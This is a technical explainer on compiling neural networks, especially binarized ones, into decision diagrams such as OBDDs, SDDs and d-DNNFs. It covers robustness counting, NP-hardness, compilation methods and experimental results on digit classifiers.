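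Both codings affect which input changes count as small. With a cut-off at 128, brightness levels 127 and 128 become different inputs, while 128 and 191 become the same input. A proof that a decision stays the same under any three bit flips doesn't cover a slight brightening of the whole image, which could push dozens of pixels over a cut-off.

Activations are harder to discretize, because training follows slopes and a step function is flat everywhere except at its jump. Shi and colleagues therefore trained with sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped curves from 0 to 1, and replaced them with steps afterwards. For the last neuron this changes nothing, since the yes-or-no decision already rounds the sigmoid's output. In a hidden layer, however, it turns an uncertain 0.55 into a firm 1, and the neurons that follow receive sums unlike those they met in training. (Max-pooling layers, which pass on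 the largest of several signals, simply become or-gates.)

Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, measured how this replacement affected the accuracy of a small image network that distinguishes zeros from ones. Its test accuracy fell from 99.73% to 99.22%, which means nearly three times as many errors. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) reports a clear drop of the same kind for networks trained as smooth versions of logic gates.

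Engineers can quantize the weights (round them to a few digits or bits) or restrict them to +1 and −1, as in a binarized neural network (BNN).

Any of these steps can change the network's decisions, and every later guarantee applies only to the discrete network. In *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that a quantized network may not keep the properties of the real-valued original. Checking one network in place of the other can miss real violations or report false ones. Deploying the discrete network itself avoids this problem. This suits BNNs, which engineers already use on small devices to save memory and energy.

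### Real weights: up to 2^(n/2) nodes

After an OBDD has tested k of a neuron's n inputs, it needs at most 2^k nodes at that level, because those inputs have 2^k possible settings. Chan and Darwiche showed a second limit. Once the first k inputs are set, the neuron's output is a function of the last n − k inputs, and the first k values affect that function only through their running total. As this total rises from very low to very high, each of the 2^(n−k) settings of the remaining inputs switches from output 0 to output 1 exactly once. The function therefore changes at most 2^(n−k) times, so there are at most 2^(n−k) + 1 different functions, and each needs only one node.

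The first limit is tighter near the top of the diagram and the second near the bottom. They meet halfway down, so the whole diagram has O(2^(n/2)) nodes, and the algorithm takes O(n2^(n/2)) time. For 20 inputs, the limits allow at most 3,080 nodes, while a full tree would have more than a million. For 256 inputs, they allow 2^128 nodes, or more than 10^38, at the halfway level alone.

The algorithm works from the bottom up and gives each node the interval of running totals that lead to the same remaining function. For the example neuron's C node, this interval runs from 0.52 to 1.57. Paths whose totals fall within a node's interval can share that node, so the algorithm doesn't have to compare whole functions. The top node's interval gives the amount by which the whole sum could shift without changing any decision, so it retains some of the margin information that the Boolean function loses.

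Some neurons need exponentially large OBDDs, according to a proof cited in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (Chubarian, Joyce and Turán, 2025). DNNFs are a more compact form, but *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* (2021) proves that for some step neurons, which are weighted sums with a threshold, even the smallest DNNF grows exponentially in √n. The same holds for d-DNNFs and SDDs, which are special cases of DNNFs. Any whole-number weights for these neurons must be very large, because small ones guarantee a small diagram.

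### Integer weights: merging equal sums

The example neuron, 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52, makes the same decisions as a simpler one, A + B − C ≥ 1. To compile the simpler neuron, Shi and colleagues' method reads the inputs in order and keeps only the running sum:

| Inputs read so far | Running sum | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | test A |
| A off | 0 | test B |
| A on | 1 | test B |
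| A and B off | 0 | output 0, whatever C is |
| exactly one of A and B on | 1 | output 1 if C is off, 0 if C is on |
| A and B on | 2 | output 1, whatever C is |

The four settings of A and B give only three sums, because "A on, B off" and "A off, B on" both give 1. The method merges these two paths as soon as they reach the same sum. In two of the three cases, the output no longer depends on C, so the program removes the nodes that test C for those cases when it reduces the diagram. This leaves the four-test OBDD from the first section.

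Let W be the sum of the absolute values of all the weights and the threshold. In the example, W is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. Running sums are whole numbers in a range at most W wide, so each level has at most about W nodes, and a diagram with n levels has O(nW) nodes. Finding a node's two successors takes one addition, so building the diagram also takes O(nW) time. For a neuron with 256 inputs and weights of +1 or −1, the table has at most 1 + 2 + … + 256 = 32,896 entries, far fewer than 2^128.

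Weights with finitely many decimals become whole numbers when we multiply them by a constant. The original example neuron becomes 115A + 95B − 105C ≥ 52, and W rises from 4 to 367. The decisions haven't changed, so the reduced diagram is the same four-test OBDD. But a compiler has to build the table before reducing it, and that table can be large for a large neuron with long decimals, because few paths reach the same sum.

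### Why one neuron is already NP-hard

The proof in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* uses number partitioning, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The numbers become the weights of a neuron whose inputs are each +1 or −1, and the neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum is above 0. Each setting of the inputs then corresponds to a way of splitting the list, and an equal split gives a weighted sum of 0.

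Flipping every input reverses the sign of the sum. If no equal split exists, the settings form pairs with one positive and one negative sum, so the neuron outputs 1 on exactly half of them. For the list 4, 2, 1, this is four of eight settings. If an equal split exists, some settings give a sum of 0, and the neuron outputs 1 on fewer than half. The list 3, 2, 1 splits into 3 and 2 + 1, and the neuron outputs 1 on three of eight settings.

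Counting takes linear time on an OBDD. If we could compile every neuron in polynomial time, we could therefore solve number partitioning in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. The argument uses only counting, so it also applies to d-DNNFs and SDDs.

This doesn't contradict the O(nW) result, because W can be exponentially larger than the description of the neuron. A 32-bit weight takes 32 bits to write down but can add more than four billion to W. As Kennedy and colleagues explain, the running-sum algorithm is only pseudo-polynomial, meaning its running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the weights but not in the number of bits needed to write them. Each extra bit per weight roughly doubles the bound. When exact compilation is infeasible, *On Bounding the Behavior of a Neuron* (Borowski and Choi, 2023) computes inner and outer bounds on the neuron's function and tightens them step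 by step.

### How many digits a neuron needs

Shi and colleagues tested how much precision a neuron can lose. They trained a single neuron on all 256 pixels to tell handwritten zeros from ones, cut its weights to a given number of digits, and compiled the result. They repeated this for ten random starting points.

With weights truncated to one digit, the neurons averaged about 97.8% accuracy on test images, and with two digits 98.6%. The OBDDs grew exponentially in size with the number of digits kept, and at five digits all ten compilations ran out of memory. Averages over all 45 pairs of digit classes showed a similar pattern. The researchers' earlier compiler, which used Chan and Darwiche's algorithm on real weights, had handled only dozens of inputs, so truncation made it feasible to compile much larger neurons.

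The size bound helps explain the failures at five digits. Suppose a neuron has 256 inputs, and we scale its weights and threshold so that the largest becomes 10^p, where p is the number of digits, and then round down. W is then at most 257 × 10^p, so nW is at most about 660,000 with one digit, 6.6 million with two and 6.6 billion with five.

Two digits were enough to recognize these test images, but the accuracy figures don't measure how often the truncated neuron agrees with the original across all 2^256 images. A verifier would need to know that to apply a guarantee about one to the other. The section on approximate circuits covers methods that bound this error.

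Truncating a finished neuron is also a crude way to get small weights. Kennedy and colleagues choose whole-number weights under a fixed budget for W, which limits the size of the OBDD in advance. Finding the budgeted neuron with the lowest mean squared error is NP-hard, so they instead treat the neuron as a naive Bayes classifier and choose the weights that make the data most likely. The logarithm of the likelihood is a sum with one term per weight, so a program can take the inputs one at a time and find the best way to divide each possible amount of the budget. For a budget B, this takes O(nB²) time. The same procedure can approximate a neuron already trained in the ordinary way.

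On pairs of 784-pixel digits, this method was more accurate than truncation and produced much smaller OBDDs. The experiments covered only single neurons. Kennedy and colleagues suggest applying the method to each neuron of a network, but small changes in many neurons could add up.

They also used running sums to study margins. The sum at the end of each path shows how far an input is from the threshold, so relabelling the end points gives an OBDD that tests whether an input lies within ε of the threshold. Deciding whether any such input exists is NP-complete for neurons in general, but easy when W is small. For a neuron that distinguished fours from nines, with W = 179, the average distance from the threshold over all 2^784 images was 13.35.

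### Building the diagram by boosting

Tang and colleagues keep the real weights and look for a smaller diagram. They use boosting, which combines many weak predictors into an accurate one. Here, each weak predictor is a single input variable.

1. List all 2^n inputs together with the neuron's output for each.
2. Find the variable that best predicts the output among the cases that are still undecided, and test it at every node in the bottom layer.
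3. If all the cases at a new node have the same output, send them to the end point 0 or 1. Merge the other nodes when their shares of 1s are similar.
4. Repeat until the diagram makes no mistakes.

This construction does not require choosing a variable order. The result, which Tang and colleagues call an aligned BDD, tests one variable per layer but may test the same variable again in a later layer. It is therefore not an OBDD, and the one-pass methods for counting and robustness do not apply directly because they rely on each path testing a variable at most once.

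The diagram has O((n²/ρ⁴) ln(1/ρ)) nodes, where ρ is the neuron's margin, so a large margin gives a small diagram. For inputs of +1 and −1, the margin is the smallest distance between the weighted sum and the threshold, divided by the sum of the absolute weights, using the weights that maximize this ratio. However, the margin can't be large if every input matters. Flipping an input that matters must, in some case, move the sum across the threshold, so its weight must make up at least a share ρ of the total. With n such inputs, ρ is at most 1/n, and the bound is at least of order n⁶ ln n. For a majority vote, an OBDD needs only about n²/4 nodes. The construction also takes time proportional to at least 2^n, which makes it impractical for a neuron with 256 pixels as inputs.

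The measured gains come from networks whose neurons have few inputs. Tang and colleagues trained ten networks on 16-by-16 images of zeros and ones. Each filter in the first layer reads only nine pixels, so it has 512 possible inputs. The researchers compiled each neuron separately, joined the results into one circuit per network and used a satisfiability check to find the robustness of test images.

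| Method for each neuron | Average gates per network | Average time for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting (Tang and colleagues) | 3,226 | 4,908 seconds |
| OBDD with real weights | 5,093 | 6,412 seconds |
| OBDD with weights cut to two digits | 45,150 | over 10 hours |

For real weights, boosting used about 37% fewer gates and 23% less time than OBDDs. The researchers tried 100 random variable orders for the OBDDs and kept the smallest diagram, so a better search might narrow the gap. The figure for two-digit weights is surprising because rounding shouldn't make a nine-input neuron's function much more complicated, and a reduced OBDD depends only on the function and the variable order. The comparison probably used unreduced running-sum tables, in which case it isn't evidence against integer weights.

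### Binarized neurons only count

In a BNN, every weight and every signal is +1 or −1. Multiplying an input by its weight gives +1 if the two agree and −1 if they don't. If m of the n inputs agree with their weights, the sum is m − (n − m) = 2m − n. The neuron's output therefore depends only on how many inputs agree with their weights.

Most BNNs also apply batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's sum before the step. It subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned number α and adds another learned number γ. With s for the sum and b for the neuron's bias, the output is +1 exactly when

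α(s + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0

After training, everything except s is fixed. If α is positive, we can rearrange the condition to s ≥ μ − b − γσ/α. Substituting 2m − n for s gives

m ≥ (n + μ − b − γσ/α)/2

Since m is a whole number, we can round the right-hand side up to k. The neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least k inputs agree with their weights, which is a cardinality constraint. If α is negative, the inequality reverses, and the neuron outputs +1 when enough inputs disagree with their weights. If α is 0, the output is constant.

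Zhang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that outputs +1 when −x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2.7 ≥ 0. The sum −x₁ + x₂ + x₃ must be at least −2.7, so m, the number of its terms equal to +1, must be at least (3 − 2.7)/2 = 0.15, which rounds up to 1. In 0/1 terms, the neuron outputs 1 when at least one of "not-x₁", "x₂" and "x₃" is true. Replacing 2.7 with any number from 1 up to, but not including, 3 would give the same function. The rounding therefore removes the real-valued parameters of batch normalization without changing what the neuron computes.

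The OBDD for "at least k of n" is a grid in which each node's position records how many statements have been true so far and how many false. A true statement moves the path down a row, and a false one moves it right by a column. The path ends at 1 after k true statements and at 0 after n − k + 1 false ones, since too few statements then remain to reach k. The grid has k rows and n − k + 1 columns, so the diagram has k(n − k + 1) + 2 nodes including the two end points, or O((n − k)k) in Zhang and colleagues' notation. The example neuron from the first section asks for at least two of A, B and not-C, so its diagram has 2 × 2 + 2 = 6 nodes, made up of four tests and two end points.

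Every statement counts equally, so the diagram has the same size under every variable order. For a neuron that reads 784 pixels, the diagram has at most 154,058 nodes. An input region such as "at most r pixels differ from this image" is also a cardinality constraint, so the same grid can represent it, as an OBDD with O(r(n − r)) nodes.

The output layer needs slightly more work because it has to choose the class with the highest score. To compare two classes, Zhang and colleagues subtract one score from the other. Inputs with the same weight for both classes cancel out, and the rest form another cardinality constraint. The network chooses a class if its score is higher than each of the others, with ties going to the class listed first. For ten digits, this gives nine constraints per class and ninety in all.

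## Compiling a whole network

Each neuron now has a small diagram over its own inputs. Wiring these diagrams together gives a circuit for the whole network, but usually not a decomposable one. Researchers have restored decomposability in four ways. They combine the neuron circuits gate by gate, compile a binarized network layer by layer for a limited set of inputs, learn the diagram by asking questions about the network, or write the network as clauses for a general-purpose compiler.

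A tiny network from Zhang and colleagues is enough to follow all four. It has three inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes:

- y₁ is 1 if at least one of "not-x₁", "x₂" and "x₃" is true. (This neuron appeared in the previous section.)
- y₂ is 1 if at least two of "not-x₁", "not-x₂" and "x₃" are true.
- The network chooses class 1 if y₁ is 1 and y₂ is 0, and class 2 otherwise.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | y₁ | y₂ | Class |
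|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

### Combining neuron circuits gate by gate

Shi and colleagues use the fact that combining two SDDs gives another SDD. They compile each neuron into a circuit, connect the circuits, and make a trivial SDD for each input of the network. Their program then works from the inputs to the output, applying each gate's operation (and, or, not) to the SDDs already built for that gate's inputs. At the output, this produces one SDD whose only variables are the network's inputs.

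In the tiny network, the program builds an SDD for y₁ and another for y₂, negates the second and conjoins the two. The result is "x₂ and (x₁ or not-x₃)", which is true for exactly the three inputs in class 1. This formula contains no hidden neurons and is simpler than the formula for y₂ alone.

Larger networks are usually harder to compile because they need many conjunctions, each of which can enlarge the circuit. An intermediate SDD can be far larger than the final one, so the program may run out of memory even when the final SDD would be small. However, the method accepts real-valued weights as long as each neuron compiles, and its result holds for every possible input.

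### The digit classifiers

Shi and colleagues tried the method on their 16-by-16 black-and-white digits, with networks that each distinguish two digits. A 3-by-3 filter moves across the image two pixels at a time and produces a 7-by-7 grid of outputs. A 2-by-2 filter then moves across that grid, also two positions at a time, and produces a 3-by-3 grid. One final neuron takes those nine values as input. Each network therefore has 49 + 9 + 1 = 59 neurons, none with more than nine inputs. The method can compile neurons this small exactly, with their full real-valued weights, so the only change to the trained network was replacing its sigmoids with step functions.

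The layout also keeps the neurons from sharing many pixels. Each of the nine values that reach the final neuron depends on a 5-by-5 patch of the image, and side-by-side patches overlap in a strip one pixel wide. Together the patches cover only 13 × 13 = 169 of the 256 pixels, because the filters stop short of the right and bottom edges. The network is therefore close to decomposable before compilation starts, which probably helps to explain the results:

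| Task | Test accuracy | SDD nodes | Average robustness, all images | Highest robustness | Average robustness, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 against 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | – | – | – |
| 1 against 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 11.77 flips | 27 flips | 4.47 flips |
| 1 against 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 3.62 flips | 13 flips | 2.61 flips |

These are small circuits for functions of 256 variables. The largest has 28,735 edges, which a laptop can search in a fraction of a second. All three networks have the same layout, but the node counts of their circuits differ by up to a factor of 29. The two networks that distinguish 1 from 2 differ only in the random seed for their starting weights, yet one's circuit has six times as many nodes as the other's. The layout therefore gives only a rough idea of how large the compiled circuit will be.

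The averages over all 2^256 images mostly reflect images that look like static. On test images, the averages fall to 4.47 and 2.61. The first network is more robust by both measures, by a factor of 3.3 over all images and 1.7 on test images. The test-image averages matter more to someone who wants to use these networks on real digits, but a SAT solver could also have computed them, so only the averages over all images need compilation.

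Averages also don't show the worst cases. For the second network, Shi and colleagues found a test image of a 1 and another of a 2 whose labels change when a single pixel is flipped.

Shi and colleagues also used the circuits to compute, for each pixel, the probability that it is white given that the network outputs "1". For the network that separates 0 from 1, pixels in the middle of the image were somewhat more likely to be white when the output was "1". They concluded from this and their other tests that the network had learned which pixels separate the two classes in the training data, not what makes a 0 differ from a 1.

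### Compiling layer by layer within a region

Most networks are more densely connected. In the binarized networks that Zhang and colleagues study, every neuron takes all the previous layer's outputs as input. Their tool, BNNQuanalyst, reduces the problem by compiling the network only for a region of inputs. A region contains either every input that differs from a given input in at most r positions, or every input that differs from it only within a chosen set of positions.

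The steps below use the tiny network as an example. The region contains 010, the input in which only x₂ is on, and the three inputs one flip away from it (110, 000 and 011).

1. Build an OBDD for the region.
2. For each neuron in the first layer, build a diagram that is true when a new variable, such as y₁, equals the neuron's output. Conjoin these diagrams with the region. The result links 010 and 110 to the hidden values (1, 0), and 000 and 011 to (1, 1).
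3. Remove the input variables to find which hidden values can occur at all. Here they are (1, 0) and (1, 1). This set becomes the region for the next layer.
4. Do the same for each further layer, join the result to the diagram for the earlier layers and remove the hidden variables between them.
5. Build a diagram for each class from the output layer's constraints and join it in the same way.

This gives one OBDD per class, and together they divide up the region. In the example, class 1 contains 010 and 110, and class 2 contains 000 and 011. Counting then shows that two of the region's four inputs are labeled differently from the one at its center.

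Step 3, which Zhang and colleagues call input propagation, makes the biggest difference. The tiny network has only four combinations of hidden values, so ruling out two saves little work. A layer of 100 neurons has 2^100 combinations, but a region with 5,051 images can produce at most 5,051 of them. Zhang and colleagues tested two networks with 100 inputs, with and without propagation, at distances of two, three and four flips. With propagation and 39 parallel workers, every run finished within 37 seconds. Without propagation, every run exceeded the limit of eight hours or 256 GB of memory.

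Propagation can't help if the region is so large that nearly every combination of hidden values occurs. On two small networks compiled for all inputs, propagation only added work. Removing variables from a diagram can also take exponential time, so the method isn't guaranteed to finish.

A second improvement changes the order of the conjunctions in step 2. The tool recursively splits the layer in half, combines each half separately and then joins the halves, rather than adding the neurons one at a time. The number of conjunctions and the final diagram stay the same, but the intermediate diagrams are smaller. For one network with 100 inputs and a distance of four flips, this cut the time on a single processor core from 6,319 seconds to 1,599.

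### How large a network it can compile

Zhang and colleagues first compiled five networks for every possible input. The networks classify MNIST images, which show handwritten digits from 0 to 9, after shrinking them to a few pixels. The times are for 39 workers:

| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Test accuracy | Nodes in all ten diagrams | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25, 20 | 14.88% | 16,834 | 0.26 seconds |
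| 16 | 64, 32, 20 | 25.14% | 19,535 | 0.96 seconds |
| 25 | 25, 25, 20 | 33.67% | 5,071,376 | 13 seconds |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.12% | 153,448,311 | 111 seconds |
| 64 | 10 | 49.16% | – | over 8 hours |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so none of the networks that compiled was much good at its task. The diagrams for 25 inputs also save surprisingly little space. There are about 33.6 million possible 25-pixel images, so a plain list of answers would have fewer than seven times as many entries as the diagrams have nodes.

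The number of inputs seems to be a poor guide to difficulty unless we also know how the neurons are connected. Shi and colleagues succeeded with 256 inputs, while compilation failed for a network with 64 inputs and only ten hidden neurons. Each of those hidden neurons takes all 64 pixels as input, whereas a first-layer neuron in Shi and colleagues' digit classifiers takes nine. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one team built SDDs for two-class networks and the other built OBDDs for ten classes.

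Regions allow much larger networks. Zhang and colleagues compiled twelve networks, eight trained on digits and four on small pictures of clothing, around ten images each. With 39 workers, all runs for two and three flips succeeded, as did 119 of 120 for four flips and 95 of 120 for five. These are the results for five of the digit networks, with times averaged over the runs that finished:

| Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Test accuracy | Up to four flips | Up to five flips |
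|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 75.16% | 64 seconds | 734 seconds |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 77.37% | 45 seconds | 1,086 seconds, 2 of 10 failed |
| 400 | 100 | 83.40% | 401 seconds | 8,938 seconds, 8 of 10 failed |
| 784 | 100 | 85.13% | 1,962 seconds, 1 of 10 failed | 5,702 seconds, 8 of 10 failed |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 86.95% | 38 seconds | 272 seconds |

The last network, with 784 inputs, four internal blocks and 200 hidden neurons, is the largest in the study. When the work appeared in 2023, Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier exact and quantitative analysis of binarized networks that large. It was easier to compile than the network above it, which has half as many hidden neurons, all in one layer. The researchers infer that the number of neurons per layer probably matters most to how hard a network is to compile. The larger network is also more robust, so fewer images in each region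 change label, and this may have kept its diagrams small.

How much does compilation save over simply trying every image in the region? For the 100-input network with one hidden layer, we can compare the size of the region with the size of the diagram for the original label, averaged over 30 images:

| Distance | Images in the region | Nodes in the diagram | Images that change label |
|---|---|---|---|
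| Up to two flips | 5,051 | 2,115 | 882 |
| Up to three flips | 166,751 | 42,545 | 35,587 |
| Up to four flips | 4,087,976 | 625,142 | 996,677 |

At four flips, the diagram has one node for every six or seven images. A computer can easily run such a small network on four million images, so compilation isn't really needed here. Compilation is easier to justify with 784 inputs, where a region of up to five flips contains about 2.45 trillion images. Trying them all would take a lot of computation, while the largest network took four and a half minutes to compile.

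About a quarter of all images within four flips get a different label, which is a much worse failing than a few rare exceptions. Separate diagrams for the classes also show which wrong labels the images get. For the largest network, every image within four flips of the ten test images that changed label was classified as a 3, a 4 or a 9.

BNNQuanalyst can also reuse a compiled region to find an image's safe distance, the number of flips it can tolerate. To extend a region from three flips to four, it compiles only the images exactly four flips away and adds them to the existing diagrams. To shrink a region, it conjoins the existing diagrams with the smaller region. Zhang and colleagues ran this search on four networks and ten images, once allowing no label changes and once allowing them in up to 3% of the region. It finished in 73 of 80 cases. With no changes allowed, the safe distance for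 the largest network ranged from one flip to at least six. For the 100-input network with one hidden layer, a single flip could change the label of seven of the ten images.

### What a result about a region covers

A region of 2.45 trillion images is a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^236 possible black-and-white images with 784 pixels. More importantly, it contains only near-copies of one image. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can change dozens of pixels, enough to take the image out of the region. The same digit in another person's handwriting would differ even more. Compiling regions around ten test images therefore gives no guarantee about an eleventh image outside those regions.

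This also weakens the argument that compiling saves computation over many questions. Once a region is compiled, questions about it take little computation, but a new image usually needs a new region and a new compilation. A user who asks one question about each of many images therefore has to compile again each time.

A region can also be defined by letting a chosen set of pixels vary while the rest stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues let 25 randomly chosen pixels vary, which gives about 33.6 million images regardless of image size. With 39 workers, all 120 runs finished, and the slowest network averaged 485 seconds. In another test, they let all 28 pixels in the top row of an image of a 0 vary. None of the 2^28 combinations, about 268 million, changed the largest network's output. This guarantee would be useful for a camera whose top row of sensors might fail, but it would not apply if even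 one pixel lower down also changed.

Sometimes the property defines the region. In the earlier loan example, the region would contain exactly the applicants with a steady job and no debts, so compiling only that region is enough to check the property. But if the network has 100 inputs, fixing these two leaves 98 free, far more than the 25 in these experiments.

### Learning the diagram by asking questions

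Shih, Darwiche and Choi took a different approach in 2019. Their method, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, starts with a guess at the diagram and improves it with two kinds of query, rather than combining neuron circuits. A membership query gets the network's output on one input. An equivalence query checks whether the current diagram agrees with the network on every input in the region. For this check, the method writes the diagram and the network as formulas and uses a SAT solver to look for an input on which they differ.

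For the tiny network, the first guess might be a diagram that always outputs "class 2". The solver could then return the input 010, which the network puts in class 1. The learner uses membership queries on related inputs to find which variable the diagram should test next, then adds a node. The process stops when the solver finds no more disagreements, and the diagram is then exact for the region.

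This approach does not have to build a huge intermediate diagram, so learning can be quick if the final diagram is tiny. But it needs many queries. For a final diagram with n nodes and m variables, it needs n equivalence queries and 6n² + n log m membership queries, and each equivalence query is an NP-complete problem.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with BNNQuanalyst on a network from the original work. It has 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, and tells 0 from 8 with 94% accuracy. Around an ordinary image of a 0, no image within five flips changes label, so the diagram is a single node and learning takes under two seconds. The results were very different around a drawing of a smiling face, which the network classifies as a 0:

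| Distance | Nodes in the learned diagram | Learning time | BNNQuanalyst, one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to two flips | 258 | 29 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Up to three flips | 1,437 | 430 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Up to four flips | 6,048 | 3,481 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Up to five flips | 12,297 | 25,645 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Up to six flips | – | over 8 hours | 0.25 seconds |

For the diagram with 12,297 nodes, the formula gives about 900 million membership queries. BNNQuanalyst needs no such queries because it uses the network's weights directly. Its diagrams for these regions are about as large as the learned ones.

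A learned diagram also gives answers for inputs outside the region, with no warning that they may be wrong. BNNQuanalyst's diagrams instead assign such inputs to no class, so a user can tell that the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Writing the network as clauses

The remaining approach treats the network as an ordinary logic problem. We write each neuron as a list of clauses, with extra variables for the hidden values, and give the clauses to a general-purpose compiler. Bertossi and León used this approach in 2023. It needs no special software for neural networks, so it benefits from any improvement in general compilers.

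For the tiny network, four clauses define y₁ and six define y₂. Two more state that y₁ is 1 and y₂ is 0, which selects class 1. The extra variables don't affect the count, because each input fixes their values. A compiler can now search for solutions and record its steps:

1. It substitutes the known values of y₁ and y₂. Four clauses remain: "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not-x₃", "x₂ or not-x₃", and "not-x₁ or x₂ or x₃".
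2. It tries x₂ = 0. The first and third clauses then force x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, which violates the fourth, so this branch has no solutions.
3. It tries x₂ = 1. Only "x₁ or not-x₃" remains.
4. It branches on x₁. If x₁ is 1, x₃ can be anything. If x₁ is 0, x₃ must be 0.

Recording this search gives the d-DNNF "x₂ and (x₁ or (not-x₁ and not-x₃))", which has 2 + 1 = 3 solutions. Practical compilers also check for groups of clauses that share no variables, which they can compile separately and join with a decomposable and-gate.

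The clause lists for larger networks can contain millions of clauses. For the network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, and a region within two flips of one image, Zhang and colleagues obtained 1.3 million clauses over about 718,000 variables. Their largest network produced 9.5 million clauses. Writing either list took little more than a minute. They tried to compile the clauses into decision diagrams for four networks at distances of two, three and four flips, but all twelve attempts exceeded eight hours. Compiling the 100-input case directly from its layers took 0.79 seconds and gave a diagram with 2,994 nodes.

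A likely reason is that the clauses obscure what the neurons do. A binarized neuron only counts, and a compiler designed around that fact can build the small grid from the previous section. A general compiler has to recover the count from thousands of clauses. The test doesn't rule out the approach, though. Zhang and colleagues built a decision diagram for each clause and conjoined them, and a compiler that searches for solutions, as in the example above, might have done better.

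*A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents dkc, a compiler that spreads the search over many machines. It divides the possible inputs into cases, such as x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and each machine compiles some of them. Because no two cases overlap, an or-gate over all the results is deterministic. The compiled pieces stay on their machines even while the system answers queries, so the whole circuit never has to fit into one computer's memory.

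Xu and colleagues tested dkc on formulas from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, with a limit of 15 minutes per formula. The established compiler d4 finished 76 of them alone. With 127 workers, each running d4 on a share of the cases, dkc finished 113. That gain is modest for so much extra hardware, and on some formulas dkc was even slower than d4 alone. Xu and colleagues think that dividing up the cases probably disrupted the order in which d4 would have chosen its variables, making it harder to find a compact circuit. The formulas are general benchmarks, so these results are only indirect evidence about neural networks.

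## Why compiled circuits blow up, and when they stay small

One of the digit classifiers with 256 inputs compiled to 203 nodes, while compilation timed out for a densely connected network with 64 inputs and ten hidden neurons. The reasons are easiest to see in an OBDD, because we can calculate its exact size from the function and the variable order.

### Distinct subfunctions

As in the diagram of a single neuron, paths through an OBDD can share a node only if they leave the same function of the remaining variables, called a subfunction. The OBDD therefore has one node testing a variable for each different subfunction that still depends on that variable after the earlier ones are set.

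Fixing the first k variables of a function leaves at most 2^k distinct subfunctions. Near the bottom of the diagram the limit is tighter, because there are only 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables. A diagram for a function of 25 variables can therefore have up to about 2.16 million nodes, nearly half of them on one level.

Almost all Boolean functions have OBDDs of exponential size, by a counting argument that de Colnet, Laarman and Lee recall in *The Compilability Thresholds of 2-CNF to OBDD* (2026). Small diagrams have short descriptions, and there are too few short descriptions to cover all 2^(2^n) functions of n inputs. But networks have short descriptions too. About 12,000 bits of weights and thresholds determine Zhang and colleagues' network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, so networks of that shape compute at most 2^12,000 of the 2^(2^100) possible functions. We can't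 tell from the counting argument whether those few functions have large OBDDs, as most functions do.

When a network has too many subfunctions, compilation fails under every variable order. A slightly larger problem can also need a much larger diagram. For the 100-input network, each extra pixel flip multiplied the diagram's size by 15 to 20. The remedy is to use a smaller input region or a network with fewer neurons per layer.

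### Bad variable orders

Sometimes a diagram is large because it tests its variables in a bad order. De Colnet and colleagues use the formula "(x₁ or x₄) and (x₂ or x₅) and (x₃ or x₆)" as an example. If we test x₁, x₂ and x₃ first, their eight settings leave eight different subfunctions, because each variable that is off forces its partner in the same clause to be on. The whole diagram then has 16 nodes, compared with 8 if we test each variable right before its partner. With 20 pairs instead of three, the sizes are about 2.1 million and 42 nodes.

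Variable order also affects diagram size in image networks. A 3-by-3 filter reads pixels from three rows, so an order that tests the image row by row leaves the sums for a whole row of filters partly computed. The diagram then needs separate nodes for many combinations of these partial sums. Testing each filter's pixels together reduces the number of nodes, but no order can do this for every filter if the filters overlap.

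Many decision-diagram programs can search for a better variable order during compilation. They try one variable in every position, leave it where the diagram is smallest, then move on to the next. This doesn't always find the best order. An SDD gives the compiler more freedom because its vtree can put related variables in the same branch.

### Intermediate results larger than the final one

A compiler that conjoins pieces one at a time also has to store the intermediate circuits. De Colnet and colleagues proved a result about random lists of two-literal clauses that shows how large these can be. With n variables, and n large, the smallest OBDD almost always behaves as follows:

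- With fewer than n/2 clauses, its size is polynomial in n.
- With between n/2 and n clauses, its size is exponential in some power of n, whatever the order.
- With more than n clauses, it has a single node, because the clauses contradict each other.

If a compiler adds 1,100 such clauses over 1,000 variables one at a time, the diagram starts to grow explosively somewhere after the 500th clause and should collapse to the end point 0 soon after the 1,000th. The compiler would probably run out of memory before then, even though a satisfiability test can quickly find contradictions among two-literal clauses.

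*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) breaks the rules of 9-by-9 Sudoku into 810 conditions, each stating that two cells differ. The circuit for one condition is tiny, but the paper reports that no existing exact compiler can compile all 810 together. It isn't clear whether the final circuit would be huge or only the intermediate circuits built along the way.

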